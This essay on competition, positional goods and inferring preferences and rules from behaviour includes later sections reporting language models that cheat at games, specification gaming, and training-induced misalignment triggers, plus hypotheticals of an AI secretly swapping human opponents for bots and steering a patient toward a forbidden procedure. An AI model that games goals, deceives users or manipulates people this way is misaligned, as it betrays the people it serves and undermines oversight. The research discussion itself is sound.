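The reader could see only one way out, which was to make some of the players NPCs (non-player characters, which the computer controls). White would win 80% of the games without learning that Black was a bot. The reader compared this to Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank. Using vast amounts of energy on fake opponents seemed wrong to the reader, and much like wireheading, which means stimulating one's own reward signal instead of getting the things the signal is supposed to track.

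The commenter who answered agreed that either there are NPCs or a lot of real people lose, and said this is just a mathematical constraint on playing against people like oneself. The commenter added that people enjoy the possibility of losing, and sometimes even enjoy losing and seeing what went wrong. Elsewhere in the thread, someone suggested that if human minds expect a partly adversarial world, a friendly AI might decide to put people in one, much as wildlife managers look after a habitat.

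### How much a good game can make up for

Suppose each player gains 3 from playing, then gains another 10 by winning or loses 10 by losing. The winner gets 13 and the loser gets −7, compared with 0 for not playing. The pair gains 6 in total whoever wins, so someone serving both players can endorse the game without favouring either.

The case for the game doesn't depend on the total, which requires adding one person's utility to another's. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives no common unit for that. If the players have equal chances of winning, each expects 3 + 5 − 5 = 3, so each would choose to play, judging only by her own utility.

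If Vera's chance of winning is p, and there are no draws, she expects

$$3 + 10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 7$$

which is at least 0 only if p is at least 0.35. The same is true of her opponent, so neither of them expects to be worse off only if Vera's chance is between 0.35 and 0.65. Outside that range, the weaker player would do better to stay at home, even though the total is still 6.

Chess ratings show how narrow this range is. The standard Elo formula converts a difference in ratings into an expected score, and a score of 0.35 corresponds to a gap of about 108 points. A player rated 1800 should therefore be happy to play someone rated 1900. Against someone rated 2000, she would expect to score only 0.24, and her expected gain would be −2.2. Draws don't change this if a draw is worth halfway between a win and a loss. She would break even only if playing were worth about 5.2 to her instead of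 3.

The example also assumes that losing hurts exactly as much as winning pleases. If a loss is worth −20, the pair's total is −4 and each player expects −2 even when the chances are equal, so anyone serving both should suggest a walk instead. The result is even worse in a large tournament. If forty people compete for one title and missing it is worth −10 to each of them, the average entrant expects 3 + 0.25 − 9.75 = −6.5. People pay to enter such tournaments, which suggests that most of them mind missing the title much less than that.

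### Whether people enjoy the risk of losing

In *Enjoying the possibility of defeat* (2015), Abuhamdeh, Csikszentmihalyi and Jalal had students play a zero-sum video game and controlled how close the scores were. The students felt most competent when they were far ahead, but they enjoyed closer games more because of the suspense. In *Why the risk of losing is more fun than an easy win* (2015), Jarrett adds that the 72 students enjoyed themselves most when slightly ahead, and that their supposed computer opponent was a well-practised researcher hidden nearby.

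In a second experiment, students played two games twice each, winning one easily both times and the other narrowly both times. When the researchers offered a final round of either game, 69% chose the one they had won narrowly. The rest tended to worry more about performing well. This shows that most of the students liked being in danger of losing, but since they had won every round, it doesn't show that they would have liked to lose.

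A larger experiment casts doubt on even that. Cutting, Deterding and colleagues (2023), in *Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment*, recruited 311 people online to play a short board game against a program that steered the final score towards a target. The target was a 15-point win for the player in the easy condition, a draw in the balanced condition and a 15-point loss in the hard condition. Everyone in the easy condition won their last game, and 94% of those in the hard condition lost it. Yet average enjoyment was similar in the easy, balanced and hard conditions (39.3, 38.2 and 37.5), and the differences could easily have been due to chance. The proportions who chose to play again (20%, 29% and 30%) did not differ significantly either.

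Cutting and colleagues also report a small correlation between winning and playing again, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that the group in which everybody won had the lowest replay rate. They acknowledge that the novelty of the game may have hidden a real effect, and that people paid to play may not care much how well they do.

If suspense matters as little as this experiment suggests, the commenter's appeal to the enjoyment of risk is much weaker. The original objection is also weaker, at least for casual games, because people who lost twice to a program enjoyed themselves about as much as people who won twice. The values of 10 for winning and −10 for losing should both be close to 0 there. The objection matters more for titles, jobs and status, which no one in these experiments stood to lose.

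### Goods that depend on rank

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for things whose value to their holder depends on having more of them than others have. Economic growth can provide everybody with a washing machine but not with a job near the top, just as nobody gets a better view when a whole crowd stands on tiptoe. First place in a tournament is purely positional, since it consists only of being ahead of the others.

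Robert Frank, another economist, has written at length about the waste in competing for such goods. One of his favourite examples, taken from Thomas Schelling, is of hockey players who skate without helmets for a slight advantage but would vote for a rule that makes everyone wear one. When they all go bareheaded, the advantages cancel out and only the danger remains. The same can happen in chess. If Vera and her opponent each hire a coach at a cost of 2, and the coaching leaves their chances unchanged, the pair's total gain falls from 6 to 2. Both of them could sincerely want the club to ban coaches. Their wishes to win would still be incompatible under the ban, but they would spend less on pursuing them.

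Researchers have tried to measure how much people care about rank by asking them to choose between imaginary worlds. *Is more always better?* (Solnick and Hemenway, 1998) helped to establish this method. In *Revisiting Positional Choice*, Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024) put such questions to 1,552 people in Germany. In one world, the respondent had a monthly income of €3,000 and others had €2,000. In the other, the respondent had €4,000 and others had €6,000. Prices were the same in both, and respondents could say they had no preference.

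About a third (32.8%) chose to be poorer but ahead of others. The figure was 25.3% for leisure time and 16.4% for debt. Their own child's IQ was the only item on which more people chose relative than absolute advantage.

Behringer and colleagues also checked whether these choices reflect comparison with others. People who said they often compare themselves with others were more likely to choose the world where they were ahead, except on the question about debt. The link remained after controlling for satisfaction with income, work ethic and views on economic growth and the environment, although for leisure it was no longer statistically significant. The researchers suspect that the income figure is too low, because people who feel short of money take the €4,000 whatever they think about rank. The leisure figure may be too high, since some people who believe in hard work prefer longer hours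 however long others work.

The questions have other limits. The choices are hypothetical, and each question offers a single exchange, so it shows whether somebody would give up €1,000 a month to be ahead but not whether she would give up €2,000. A preference for rank may also be inherited from the results people expect rank to bring. Parents might want a child to be cleverer than other children because good schools have few places. If good schools had room for everyone, many of these parents might choose the higher IQ even if other children were cleverer still.

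### Leaving the wish out of the count

Someone adding up what everybody wants could ignore wishes that require other people to do badly. John Harsanyi proposed something like this in a 1977 essay on morality and rational behaviour. He would exclude clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they are what a person really wants, because he thought utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others. In his view, a spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, though the hostile part of his personality does not.

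This may not cover the wish to win. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes such preferences as people's willingness to make others worse off even when this makes them worse off too, as in games where people can pay to destroy each other's money. A chess player also works to make her opponent lose, but she gets a win in return. Suppose Vera has already secured first place and her old rival is still playing for second. If she stays in the hope that the rival loses, that hope is probably partly malicious, and Harsanyi would ignore it, but if she goes home, her wish to win was about her own result.

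The wish for rank blurs this distinction. A German respondent who picked the €3,000 world gave up €1,000 a month and made the average other person €4,000 a month poorer. She may not have wished anyone harm, but if all she wants is to be ahead, destroying other people's money works as well as earning more. The rules of a game limit how a player can get ahead by harming others. Vera can get ahead of her opponent by drugging his coffee, but that wouldn't satisfy a wish to outplay him, because he has to be awake to play.

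Wirt (2026) argues in *Humanomics, Envy, and Social Behavior* that a leader's wish to stay ahead isn't envy. Vernon Smith and Bart Wilson had modelled a kind of envy felt from a position of advantage. Wirt replies, drawing on Aristotle and Adam Smith, that a person can envy only someone to whom she feels inferior. If so, a rule against counting envy would exclude the loser's resentment of the champion but still count the champion's wish to stay on top, which seems backwards.

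Ronald Dworkin drew the line differently in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), separating personal preferences, about what one enjoys oneself, from external preferences, about what other people get. Suppose a town is choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. Dworkin objects that counting their support would count the swimmers' interests twice. On this view Vera's wish for the title is personal and still counts, although Dworkin admits that the two kinds can be hard to separate.

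Many law-level preferences are at least partly external. A club member who no longer plays but wants the club's tournaments to stay honest has an external preference, because it is about the conditions under which others compete. Vera's vote for the phone ban is also partly external, insofar as she wants honest play in games she isn't in. The answer to the chess puzzle relied on law-level preferences because both players could satisfy them. Dworkin's filter, applied strictly, would discard many of these preferences and keep the wishes to win, which caused the problem.

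Ng (1999) would not count a concern for other people's welfare that makes no difference to one's own happiness, but he would count the happiness people get from seeing others do well. In chess, this approach would count both Vera's delight at winning and her opponent's misery at losing.

Ignoring the wish to win creates a practical problem. If we delete the 10 and the −10 from the example, the game is worth 3 to each player at any odds. Someone who counted only the 3s would see nothing wrong with pairing a beginner against the champion every week, or with letting the organiser rig the pairings, provided the players enjoyed the chess. Excluding the wish to win satisfies the preference for a game but puts nothing in place of the preference for winning it. Heath (1988), who is not the business ethicist of the same name, argues that putting Harsanyi's theory into practice would probably violate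 one of its own most fundamental principles. The exclusion is clearly in tension with one principle, Harsanyi's view that people's own wants determine what is good for them.

The reader in the thread went further than Harsanyi and asked why a utility function so close to a chimpanzee's should guide a superintelligence at all. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, also doubt that AI should be aligned with human preferences as they are, and mention sociopaths and sadists. But ignoring a sadist's preferences is much easier to justify than ignoring a chess player's wish to beat an opponent who has agreed to play.

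### A fair chance instead of a win

An organiser who can't let both players win can still give both a good chance of winning. In the example, an even chance is worth 3 to each player before the game, and neither has reason to complain about the arrangement. After the game, though, the loser has −7. She had a fair chance to win, but her wish to win wasn't satisfied.

Repetition reduces the difference. Suppose Vera plays a hundred games against equals. She expects a total gain of 300, and she ends up worse off than if she had stayed at home only if she wins fewer than 35 games, which happens about one time in a thousand. A club that pairs people of similar strength can therefore give nearly everyone a season in which the wins and the pleasure of playing outweigh the losses. The conflict is much less severe for someone who wants to win games than for someone who wants to be champion, because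 the club still has only one champion each season. A member who wins half her games against equals also doesn't climb the rankings.

The organiser can also even out the chances with handicaps, for example by making the stronger player start without a knight. This suits people who want a close game. But a strong player may want to win partly to show that she is better. If the handicap is perfect, she wins half her games, and only people who know about the missing knight can tell from her results that she is stronger. The handicap gives her suspense, which she may not want, in place of a chance to prove herself.

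### More contests, so that more people can win

Nozick discussed a related problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought that people judge how good they are at something by comparing themselves with others. He imagined a man in an isolated mountain village who can sink 15 basketball shots out of 150. Everyone else there can sink only one, so the man thinks he is very good at it until a professional player comes along.

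If self-esteem depends on comparison, making everyone equal in one respect may not help, because people will compare themselves in another. Nozick suggested that a society could reduce differences in self-esteem by having many things to excel at and no common view of which matter most. A chess club could do this by adding prizes for blitz, for problem-solving and for the best game by a junior, so that more members could be the best at something.

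How well this works depends on what the members care about. A member who wants to be good at something, and doesn't much mind what, can get exactly that from the problem-solving prize. For a member who wants to be the club's best player at classical chess, the prize is a substitute. And if everyone agrees that the classical title is the one that counts, the members will soon rank the prizes, and the new ones will be worth little to their winners.

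The German survey suggests that this difficulty is serious outside the club. Income and children's intelligence drew the largest shares of positional answers, and both matter to nearly everyone. Some people in a town might care about choral singing and others about growing marrows, each group largely indifferent to the other's trophies, but it is harder to imagine half the parents not minding how clever their children are.

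### Opponents who are not people

When a player beats an artificial opponent, no human loses. If she wins 80% of her games against bots, and values those wins as highly as any others, she expects 3 + 8 − 2 = 9 from each game, compared with 3 from an even game against a person. Every player in the club could have this higher expected value at the same time. An AI that served all of them and counted only how they felt would have good reason to secretly replace their opponents with bots.

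The charge of wireheading is partly right. A player facing a bot really plays chess, unlike someone in Nozick's machine, who only seems to. She chooses her moves, sees what went wrong and improves. If the bot plays honestly at a level slightly below hers, she really outplays it. If it throws the game, as the program in Cutting and colleagues' easy condition tried to do, her victory is partly the bot's doing. But she doesn't beat a person in either case. If she wanted to beat a person, she has failed, even if she never finds out. Nozick thought we would refuse to enter the machine because we want to do things, not just experience doing them, and a player who wants to beat people can object to secret bots for the same reason.

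Many people seem to want a human opponent. *Increasing motivation in robot-aided arm rehabilitation with competitive and cooperative gameplay* reports how 30 healthy people ranked three versions of a game: alone against a computer, against each other, and together against a computer. Nineteen outscored the computer when they played it alone, but only 2 of the 30 liked that version best, and 15 liked it least. When they played each other, 15 had to lose, often by a lot, and 23 found this version the most stressful. It was still the most popular version, with 15 people liking it best and 8 liking it least. Every pair won in the cooperative version, but slightly fewer people, 13, liked it best, and 7 liked it least.

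By changing only what players believe about their opponent, some experiments rule out the possibility that people prefer human opponents because computers play differently. *Who but not where* (Cairns, Cox and colleagues, 2013) describes one in which pairs of people played a version of Pong. Some thought they were facing a computer, others a person online, and others the person in the room, but they always played each other. What they believed clearly affected how much they enjoyed the game. In their own experiments, Cairns and colleagues found that players felt more absorbed when playing a person than a computer, but whether the person was in the same room made no significant difference. *Can Machines Think?* similarly reports that 20 people who played against a computer, two robots and a human had more fun the more human-like their opponent was, although they made much the same choices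 against all four.

Openly offering players bots to play against will therefore disappoint many of them, and doing it secretly works only by deceiving them. Someone who counts only happiness, as Ng seems to, may accept the deception if nobody discovers it, but someone who counts preferences can't, because the players would object if they knew.

Many winners also want other people to know that they won. UCLA Anderson Review describes research which estimates that success nobody else sees matters to people at most 19.3% as much as success that others see. On average, the subjects would have accepted an actual grade one point lower in return for others believing it was one point higher. Someone who wants this recognition would get little of it from beating bots in private. For her to enjoy being champion, the other members have to believe that she is, so they can't also believe that they are.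 To let every member enjoy being champion, the AI would have to stop them from comparing accounts or replace each member's rivals with bots too, which would put her in something much closer to Nozick's machine.

Games can be worth playing without this much deception. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a future in which machines can do everything useful better than people can. He considers games as one source of purpose in such a world, because a player can adopt the goal of achieving something by her own efforts, which no machine can do for her. This already happens in chess, where programs have long been stronger than any human and people hold tournaments that ban them. The ban preserves the game and the struggle, which is all that Nguyen's striving players want, but someone still comes last.

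The reader's proposal also assumes that the NPCs don't mind being NPCs. That is a safe assumption for a chess program, but the reader wanted opponents that players couldn't tell from people, for status and sexual competition as well as for chess. A bot that could pass for a rival over many years would have to behave as if defeat hurt it. If defeat really did hurt it, its −7 should be counted along with everyone else's.

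## Inferring the two preferences from behaviour, in people and in AI systems

Nobody can tell whether defeat hurts a bot just by watching it play, and it is also hard to tell why a player follows the rules. A woman who plays legally all season may care about the rules, fear the arbiter, or never have been offered enough to break them.

### Refusing £10 and taking £20

Suppose a player can make money by breaking a rule. She turns down £1, then £5, then £10, but takes £20. Perhaps keeping the rule is worth a fixed amount to her, as drawing lots was to Vera in the separable case. Perhaps she thinks no gain could justify breaking it. Or perhaps she fears the penalty and doesn't care about the rule.

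Her refusals fit all of these explanations. Unless the £20 breach was a slip, it shows that she doesn't treat the rule as unbreakable. No number of refusals could have shown that she does, because someone could always have offered her more.

Her choices could reflect either the value she places on keeping the rule or the fine she expects for breaking it. If keeping the rule is worth c to her, she breaks it whenever the gain is more than c, so c must be between £10 and £20. If the arbiter has a chance q of catching her and fining her F, she breaks the rule whenever the gain is more than qF. A 20% chance of a £75 fine therefore explains her choices just as well as valuing the rule at £15. Offering her £12 or £17 would locate her threshold more exactly but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

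She may also have both reasons, in which case her threshold is

$$g^* = c + qF$$

An experimenter can separate the two terms by changing the chance of detection. Suppose her threshold is £15 when the arbiter catches one cheat in five, and £10 when he catches one in ten. The drop of £5 must equal 0.1F, so F is £50 and c is £5.

Another way is to change the rule. The club could abolish it but keep the charge, so that anyone who does what the rule used to forbid still has the same chance of paying the same sum. A player who feared the fine has as much reason to hold back as before, but a player who cared about the rule doesn't. Her threshold in each situation would be:

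| | At first | No chance of detection | Rule abolished, charge kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule is worth £15 to her | £15 | £15 | £0 |
| She expects to lose £15 in fines | £15 | £0 | £15 |
| The rule is worth £5 and she expects to lose £10 | £15 | £5 | £10 |

With real people, the results would be harder to interpret. When the club stops looking for cheats, a player may conclude that everyone else is cheating and see no point in being the only honest one. Her threshold would then fall even if she had never feared the arbiter. If she still turns down £5 after the club has abolished both the rule and the charge, she must have another reason to refuse, such as the effort of cheating.

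These tests measure only a compliance preference. Vera, who would break the phone ban for very little if nobody could catch her, would appear not to care about the ban. To find a law-level preference, an experimenter could offer people a chance to pay to uphold the rule for others. Suppose a player can pay £4, anonymously, to mend the metal detector at a distant tournament she will never enter. She has no reason to pay if she only fears penalties or only minds breaking rules herself. If she pays, she probably wants other people to play under the ban, though perhaps only because she expects it to make them happier. Offering Vera the chance to mend the detector at her own club would reveal less, because she gains when her opponents are honest.

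### What observation alone cannot settle

All these tests assume that people act fairly sensibly on what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward and a planner that turns it into actions, as Armstrong also did in his post on preferences. They prove that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, since the planner might ignore the reward. So the player who took £20 may have wanted never to break the rule and blundered once, or she may have wanted to break it every time and blundered on the first three occasions.

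Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out these ones, even though they seem contrived. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The planner and reward together determine the person's behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But an absurd explanation can be almost as simple as the behaviour. For example, the person might want nothing and have a planner that simply lists what she does. Absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest.

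Reversing both the reward and the planner also barely changes the complexity of the explanation, so we can't use simplicity to tell a Vera who wants to win and is good at chess from a Vera who wants to lose and is extraordinarily bad at losing.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones because they include judgements about people's mistakes that the behaviour doesn't contain, such as how far an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay for a box of chocolates. This argument is informal, since nobody has precisely defined a sensible explanation. The results about complexity also depend on choosing a reasonable computer language, because in a strange enough language the sensible explanation could have the shortest program.

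Watching someone in more situations can resolve some of the usual ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, but not necessarily this one. An observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or how they tend to go wrong. They point out that people constantly judge each other's motives and often agree, so people must share some of these assumptions. An experimenter who changes the chance of detection therefore learns something if she can assume that players don't reliably do the opposite of what they want.

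### Wanting something for its results

Even with these assumptions, it is hard to tell an inherited preference from a procedural one. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. A utility function can record that she values both being vaccinated and not having the flu, but not that she values the first because of the second. De Font-Reaulx proposes calculating an outcome's value as its intrinsic value plus the difference the person thinks it makes to other things she values.

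Suppose the phone ban is worth 5 to Vera and winning is worth 10. If she thinks the ban raises her chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6, the increase accounts for 2 of the 5, and the other 3 may be a procedural preference. If she thinks the ban raises her chance from 0.1 to 0.6, the increase accounts for all 5. An observer who doesn't know how much she thinks the ban improves her chances can't tell how much she cares about the ban itself.

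His point applies to utilities that cover one outcome at a time. A function such as U(r, x) does better because it can compare two rule sets with the result held fixed, but it holds fixed only the results that x includes. If x covers only titles and money, and Vera also supports the ban to impress the club secretary, her preference will look procedural when it isn't.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar complaint about inferring what people value from what they choose. Someone who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. Economists have tried to filter out choices made under conditions such as addiction, but the paper notes that they need an outside standard to decide which conditions to exclude.

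Researchers can check such inferences in artificial agents, whose motives they can assign in advance. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) uses agents built on language models, which can maintain an assigned character through thousands of decisions. When one agent helped another, its motive could have been altruism, an exchange of favours or an attempt to build a coalition. The study concludes that nobody could tell these motives apart without access to the agent's reasoning. Agents with good characters were unexpectedly ambiguous.

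*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) is more optimistic, reporting that a utility model with more parameters than usual can recover the values behind people's choices in fine detail, along with a reliable estimate of the uncertainty. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because the method assumes a model of how people turn their values into choices. A richer model may well separate motives that a simpler one cannot, but its accuracy still depends on its assumptions about how people choose.

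Knowing what an agent wants may also not be enough to predict what it will do when conditions change. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that has learned exactly how well two treatments work. Doctors then want to use it for patients whose blood pressure another drug holds at a fixed level. Two possible models of the disease fit all the observations so far. In one, the first treatment succeeds for 20% of these patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. Observers who don't know which model the AI has learned can't predict which treatment it will choose.

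Bellot and colleagues prove that observers can sometimes rule out particular decisions under a new condition, and that this is easier when the condition was already common in the data. For a chess club, a season of honest play under a working metal detector may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when the detector breaks, and anyone who wants to know has to try switching it off.

### Working out a rule from what people avoid

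Some researchers try to infer rules separately from rewards. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the observer already knows the reward. The observer predicts what people would do without restrictions, then looks for things they were expected to do often but never did.

In their model, the probability of a path rises exponentially with its reward. Forbidding some paths makes the remaining ones more likely:

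$$P(\text{path}) = \frac{e^{R(\text{path})}}{Z(C)}$$

Here R is the reward of the path, and Z(C) is the sum of $e^{R}$ over every path that the constraints C allow. Since the reward is known, only constraints that reduce Z(C) can make the observed paths more likely.

Suppose a club member wants to get from her board to the tea urn by a short route. The model predicts that she will go through the hall 49% of the time, through the library 49% of the time, and around by the car park 2% of the time. She goes through the hall ten times in a row. Without any constraint, this has a probability of about 0.0008. If the library is off limits, the probability rises to about 0.67. Forbidding the car park instead raises it only to about 0.001, because she would rarely have gone that way anyway. The observer therefore infers that the library is off limits.

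Scobee and Sastry's algorithm repeats this step. From the constraints that none of the observed paths breaks, it adds the one that removes the largest share of the predicted paths, then makes new predictions. It stops when another constraint would hardly improve the match between the predictions and what people did.

They tested the algorithm on 100 paths through a simulated nine-by-nine grid, and the constraints it found were all real. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was to the right and nobody would have wanted to move that way. They also had 16 volunteers walk across a room, first with a clear floor so that the reward could be learned from their paths, and then with an obstacle in the way. The algorithm detected the obstacle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others.

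The missed diagonal move illustrates the general problem that a rule against something nobody wants to do doesn't affect behaviour, even if people care about the rule. Members of a chess club might feel strongly that players should not bribe the arbiter, but an observer couldn't infer this rule if nobody had ever been tempted to break it.

The method also can't infer a rule that anyone in the data has broken. If the club member cuts through the library once in a hundred trips, the algorithm will never classify the library as off limits. It would also find no rule in the behaviour of the player who took £20. Scobee and Sastry hoped to relax this requirement in later work.

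The algorithm also does not distinguish rules from other constraints. In the car example, a speed limit and a weak engine both count as constraints, although only the speed limit is a rule. Similarly, the volunteers may have walked round the obstacle to avoid tripping over it.

Later methods kept the assumption that the observer knows the reward. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds directly on Scobee and Sastry's formulation. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the assumption is common because different combinations of rewards and constraints can produce the same behaviour. A player who never checks her phone may badly want to win but respect the ban, or she may not care enough about winning to check it. Researchers therefore usually take the reward as given and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains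 the behaviour.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes versions that also penalise large sets of constraints, since otherwise the best explanation would be that people are allowed to do only what they have already done. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) draws on the same model of behaviour.

### Learning the norms of a group

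Watching several people with different aims makes it easier to recognise a shared rule. If hungry, greedy and generous people all leave the last biscuit, they are probably following a norm. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built artificial agents that learn norms this way. Each agent assumes the others follow the same norms while pursuing their own interests, so it treats behaviour that seems to go against someone's interests as evidence of a norm.

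The agents gather apples in a simulated world. A nearby river gets dirty over time, which slows the apples' regrowth. Some norms forbid actions, such as picking apples on another agent's land, while others require them. For example, cleaners must clean the river when it is more than 30% polluted.

The agents learn by Bayes' rule. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 5% chance of a norm against picking apples on other agents' land. It expects a neighbour to leave such an apple alone 90% of the time if the norm exists and 10% if it doesn't. After it sees a neighbour leave one apple, its confidence in the norm rises to 32%. After it sees three apples left alone, its confidence is 97%, above the 95% threshold at which Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan count a norm as learned.

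In one experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five norms, and had to pick these norms out of 68 possibilities. After 300 steps it had learned 83% of the real norms on average, whereas earlier methods that learned by trial and error needed millions of steps. But only 32% of the norms it had learned were real, so it had learned roughly four of the five real norms and nine that didn't exist.

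The newcomer inferred some imaginary norms from coincidences. The cleaners never let the river get very dirty, so nobody ever moved about while it was more than 55% polluted, and the newcomer concluded that moving about was forbidden then. It also ended up only 40% confident in a real norm, that farmers must pay their cleaners in apples, because farmers had to catch up with the cleaners first and often failed. Someone new to a chess club could similarly fail to notice a rule that players often break by accident.

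In the equations, an agent's total reward is its own reward minus a penalty for each norm it breaks, weighted by its confidence that the norm exists. The two terms are additively separable, but the norm term is a preference for compliance, and none of the agents prefers one set of norms to another. In a further experiment, groups of agents that started without norms came to agree on some, many of which served no purpose. The agents kept rules that none of them had wanted because each believed the rules existed and disliked breaking them.

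Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan deliberately leave open why agents comply with norms, partly because designers can often build machines that want to follow them. They suggest adding punishment to later versions, where it would be evidence that a norm exists and a reason to obey it. Their method could then identify a norm from the behaviour of agents who comply only because they fear punishment, but it wouldn't show whether any of them would vote to keep the norm.

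### AI systems that win without playing

Language models sometimes pursue a score and ignore the rules for earning it. *Winning at All Cost* (2025) describes an experiment in which models played noughts and crosses against a program designed to play perfectly. Some models interfered with the game itself to get a winning result. When instructed not to lose, they often quit instead of making a move that might lead to a loss.

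If winning by cheating doesn't count as winning, the models that interfered with the game didn't do what the experimenters had asked. They may have had no way to tell that their instructions assumed legal play, or they may have registered the rules and given them little weight. Against a perfect opponent, legal play could at best have produced a draw, so a model that treated the instruction to win as overriding had no legal way to follow it.

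Researchers call this kind of behaviour specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a goal in a way its designers didn't intend. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models from all the leading AI companies and found it in a wide variety of them. Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason made it substantially more common, as did letting a model reason for longer before acting. Standard precautions at the time of use reduced it but did not eliminate it. In most of the tests, though, at least one model rarely cheated, so cheating was avoidable in those tests.

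A model that reasons for longer has more chance to discover an exploit. If it cheats less when it reasons briefly, this may be only because it hasn't found a way to cheat, like a player who would use a phone if she knew which program to install. Its good behaviour may therefore not show a preference for the rules. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the cheating came from exploits that earlier training had rewarded and how much from the style of reasoning that such training encourages. They had no access to the companies' training data, and most of the models didn't reveal their full reasoning.

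Cheating also makes it harder to measure how capable a system is. Suppose a system completes 60 of 100 tasks, 25 of them by cheating. An evaluator who counts cheating as success gives it 60, and one who counts it as failure gives it 35. The lower score may understate its ability, since it might have completed some of the 25 honestly if it had tried. The higher score is more a measure of how many tasks it can pass when cheating is accepted.

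### Asking for the exploit during training

Asking a model to cheat during training can stop it from learning to cheat. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained language models on examples of bad behaviour, such as code that passes the tests supplied with a task but fails on any other input. They changed the instructions in these examples to request such code explicitly. The models then didn't learn to write it when given ordinary instructions, and they kept most of their useful abilities.

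The models may have learned that cheating was acceptable in training because someone had asked for it, but not acceptable elsewhere. Similarly, a player who takes back moves in friendly games, where her opponent has invited her to, doesn't become a cheat in tournaments.

A simpler explanation doesn't require the model to represent rules at all. Wichers and colleagues found that an instruction works better if it makes the model misbehave strongly before any training. If the instruction alone produces bad code, the model has little left to learn from the examples, so its behaviour without the instruction hardly changes.

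Later results are also hard to explain if models understand permission. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained eight copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on code with security flaws. Such training can make a model behave badly on subjects unrelated to code. To prevent this, the researchers told the model in every training example that it was a malicious, evil assistant. The trained models still misbehaved under several other standing instructions, including a benign one. A benign instruction doesn't permit bad behaviour, so a model that had learned when bad behaviour was allowed should not have misbehaved under it.

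*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) notes that the bad behaviour can return when someone restores the original instruction or closely paraphrases it, so the models aren't responding only to an exact phrase. The paper treats the instruction as a learned trigger and tests a remedy that trains the model to respond as it would if the instruction were absent. A close paraphrase shares many of the original's words as well as much of its meaning, so this result doesn't settle whether the model responds to meaning or wording.

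A better test would separate the two. Researchers could train a model with an instruction that allows an exploit without requesting it. They could then test it separately with the same permission in another language and with a sentence that forbids the exploit in nearly the same words. A model that had learned about permission would use the exploit only after the translated permission, whereas one that responded to wording would be more likely to use it after the prohibition. Varying who gives the permission would also be useful, since an opponent can't suspend the phone ban. But passing all these tests would show only that a model can tell what the rules allow, which Vera can do too.

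### Whether an AI should obey the law or value it

Developers who can influence an AI's preferences have to decide what its attitude to the law should be. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) thinks most earlier writers treated law as a way to identify when an AI misbehaves. He would also like AIs to learn from the solutions that courts and legislatures have developed over centuries for dealing with agents who act for other people.

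Suppose you ask an AI assistant to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, when the Indianapolis 500 has pushed room prices up to $1,000. The law of agency implies that it should serve you and not choose the hotel that pays its developer the highest commission. Legal methods of interpretation could help it work out whether you want to see the race or would prefer a cheaper room in the next city. Criminal law implies that it shouldn't blackmail the hotelier into giving you a discount, even if you wouldn't mind.

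A critic might object that legislators wrote existing laws for existing technology, so an AI that followed building codes to the letter might fit fire-resistant materials to a structure in space, where there is no oxygen for a fire. A defender can answer that the AI needs to follow only a carefully chosen set of laws and could ask for a ruling in doubtful cases. The critic may still say that legal constraints could only worsen the conduct of an AI that already had good values. That is true if its values are perfect, but developers can't easily check whether they are.

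An AI that obeyed the law without valuing it could also cause trouble without breaking any rules. Suppose a patient asks for a cure, and the AI knows of an effective drug but favours a procedure that the law forbids. It could tell her only about the procedure and let her campaign to legalise it. Such an AI has a compliance preference but no law-level preference, and it has a motive to get rid of any law that prevents what it wants.

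Giving an AI a law-level preference would remove this motive but create other risks. An AI that cared above all about preserving the law might resist changes that voters want, or break one law to protect the rest, like the player who smuggles in a phone to expose poor security. To avoid both, developers would need to give the AI a compliance preference as well, and make its law-level preference include the procedures for changing laws.

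*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that the people affected by an AI negotiate standards specific to its role. An AI arbiter at a chess tournament should be indifferent to who wins. Vera's AI coach should help her win, but only by improving her play. Both roles would require the AI to follow the phone ban, but not to have an opinion on whether it is a good rule.

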